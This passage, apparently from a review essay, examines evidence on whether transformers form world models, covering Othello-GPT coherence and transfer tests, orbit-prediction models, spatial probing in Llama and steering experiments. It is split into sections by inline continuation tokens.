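| Random | 98.3 | 98 | 100 | 97 |

The version trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues studied, passes the critics' test. The championship version fails it, although a probe can decode most of its board. A model may learn the rules better from random play than from expert play, but the championship model also trained on only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the random-game model. The order of an expert's moves may reveal something about the player, so treating the same board differently depending on move order could help a model predict expert play. This does not explain the championship model's illegal moves after a detour.

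Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it passed the compression test only 21% of the time. The highest pass rate on that test was 53%, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

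### Learning something new

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether sequence models rely on the state of the world when they learn a new task. For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labeled move sequences, and examined how it labeled other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should give two sequences the same label if they lead to the same board, but not consistently do so if they lead to different boards.

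The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for equal boards and 0.62 for different boards, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The pretrained model confused different boards most often when they had the same legal moves, so Vafa and colleagues conclude that it tends to group boards by their legal moves.

The score for different boards may understate how well the model represents the board. The test used short openings that were all rearrangements of the same moves, so many of the boards were similar. A model with a perfect representation could reasonably give similar boards the same label, which would lower its score. The score for equal boards is better evidence, because such a model should give identical boards the same label.

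Pretraining clearly helped in a more natural test of transfer from the same paper, in which the transformer had to learn simple facts about the board. Its accuracy at identifying which color had more discs was 95.6% with pretraining and 75.4% without. Its accuracy at identifying whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half was 96.5% with pretraining and 85.5% without.

Vafa and colleagues also report that models with better scores on the labeling test transfer better, but their table omits the signs of the correlations. The three correlations with accuracy are negative when recalculated from the printed scores of all ten networks (−0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so higher scores went with worse transfer. One untrained network accounts for much of this effect.

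Their other main example is planetary motion. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's law:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The task is hard partly because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, while its acceleration does not. An orbit around a much heavier sun therefore reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. The comparison model that recovered Newton's law received the masses directly. The transformer received only two known forces from each test orbit, which partly make up for the missing masses. But in a separate test on the solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the planet's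 mass did not matter, and the predictions were still poor. The missing masses therefore weaken the evidence from the strange formulas more than they weaken the general finding.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training setup. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so it had to learn which bins were neighbors. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the learned token vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates with added noise, and varied how many past positions the models could use.

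| Past positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with 100 positions is called Keplerian because it seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, and the model with two positions is called Newtonian. The Keplerian model made smaller errors, so accurate prediction did not require a representation of force.

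Liu and colleagues' result only partly answers Vafa and colleagues, who tested whether a model could use physics in a new task. Liu and colleagues tested whether a probe could decode the force, and all their orbits had the same central mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Fine-tuning both of their models on a few known forces would show whether the Newtonian one learns the law faster.

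### One model or many local rules

The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, by Lin, Schonbrun and others, gave a name to the view that such networks hold many local rules instead of one model. Vafa and colleagues cite it in support of their results. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarizes the post as describing a neuron that responds to a move that traps discs and then updates the model's representation of those discs. This rule operates on the board representation, so finding it is not evidence against that representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) likewise describes a two-step process in which the model updates its board representation and then uses it to find legal moves.

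The rules of Othello are themselves local, since whether a move is legal depends only on the lines of discs that run through one square. A network with a correct rule for every line would compute the right board in every game, however many neurons those rules were spread across. The important question is whether the network's rules cover all cases and agree with one another.

Othello-GPT's predictions nearly match the rules of the game. Its top prediction is an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability it gives to all illegal moves, which stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. The mismatch is far larger for the Manhattan models trained on shortest routes.

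### From a layout to a map

A map should stay the same when someone describes the place differently. Martorell tested this with a 5-by-5 grid containing an agent and a goal. Llama-3.1-8B received the grid in six formats, including coordinates, a drawing made of symbols, and prose. Linear probes could decode the positions in every format. But accuracy fell sharply when Martorell tested a probe trained on one format on another, and in the last layer only probes tested on their own format clearly beat chance. The model got the agent to the goal in 66% of trials with one version of the coordinates, but in at most 30% with the drawings and prose.

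Martorell also found individual units that correlate with position in all six formats, and interprets them as signs of a shared spatial model. They may be, but a plot from any one format would look just as convincing if the model had six unrelated layouts. A direct check would be to estimate location vectors from one format and test them on the others.

### From a successful push to a coherent model

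Most steering experiments change one fact and check one kind of answer. If steering the cup's activations along the "right" direction changes the answer to "Is the cup to the left or right of the lamp?", the model uses that direction for that question. It might still use different information to answer which object is in the middle.

Kang and colleagues' results go further, because one set of location vectors affected answers about left and right, near and far, and whether an object was between two others. A full test would change the model's activations to move the cup from the left end of the shelf to the right, ask every possible question about the three objects, and check whether a single arrangement fits all the answers. Song and colleagues' paired questions are a small version of this test that leaves the activations unchanged.

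Both kinds of evidence exist for Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues showed that changing the board represented in its activations changes the moves it predicts, and Vafa and colleagues showed that its predictions are coherent. The second result does not follow from the first. It also comes from a network trained on 20 million examples of one game, whereas a vision-language model learns about shelves and photographs along with many other things.

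### From failure to absence

Failure on a task does not prove that a model lacks the relevant representation. The maze-solving model Stan failed when the input listed more connections than it had seen in training, because its learned position embeddings could not handle the longer list. When Spies and colleagues instead activated an extra connection in its internal states, Stan took that connection into account in 35% of cases, so the rest of the network could sometimes use it.

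A model's failure is better evidence that it lacks a map if the same model succeeds when given the map in a usable form, as the models Lepori and colleagues tested often did with explicit coordinates. Even then, the model may have a map that it cannot retrieve from the earlier text.

### Facts and words

Much of the disagreement about Othello-GPT is over what "world model" means. Both sides can accept that probes decode the board from its activations, that changing that representation changes its moves, and that the version trained on random games is coherent. That version therefore has a world model by the decodable, causal and coherent definitions. Whether it also meets the definition based on new tasks is a factual question, and the evidence is mixed. Pretraining helped it count discs but did not help it treat identical boards alike.

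The dispute over whether LLMs understand the world is also verbal. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as support for the view that "LLMs build world models" and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts the interventions as evidence that the model represents the board and uses that representation to make predictions. If "understanding" means only that, the claim is correct for Othello. Calling the representation a "world model" is not evidence of understanding in any stronger sense.

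Whether the Othello-GPT findings extend to general language models is an empirical question. The steering results for location vectors in images and descriptions meet the causal definition for simple scenes. They do not establish coherence, which requires the model to give the same answers across descriptions, question types and viewpoints. The taxi results show that a model can lack coherence even if it gives valid directions almost every time, since it can still fail after one unexpected turn.
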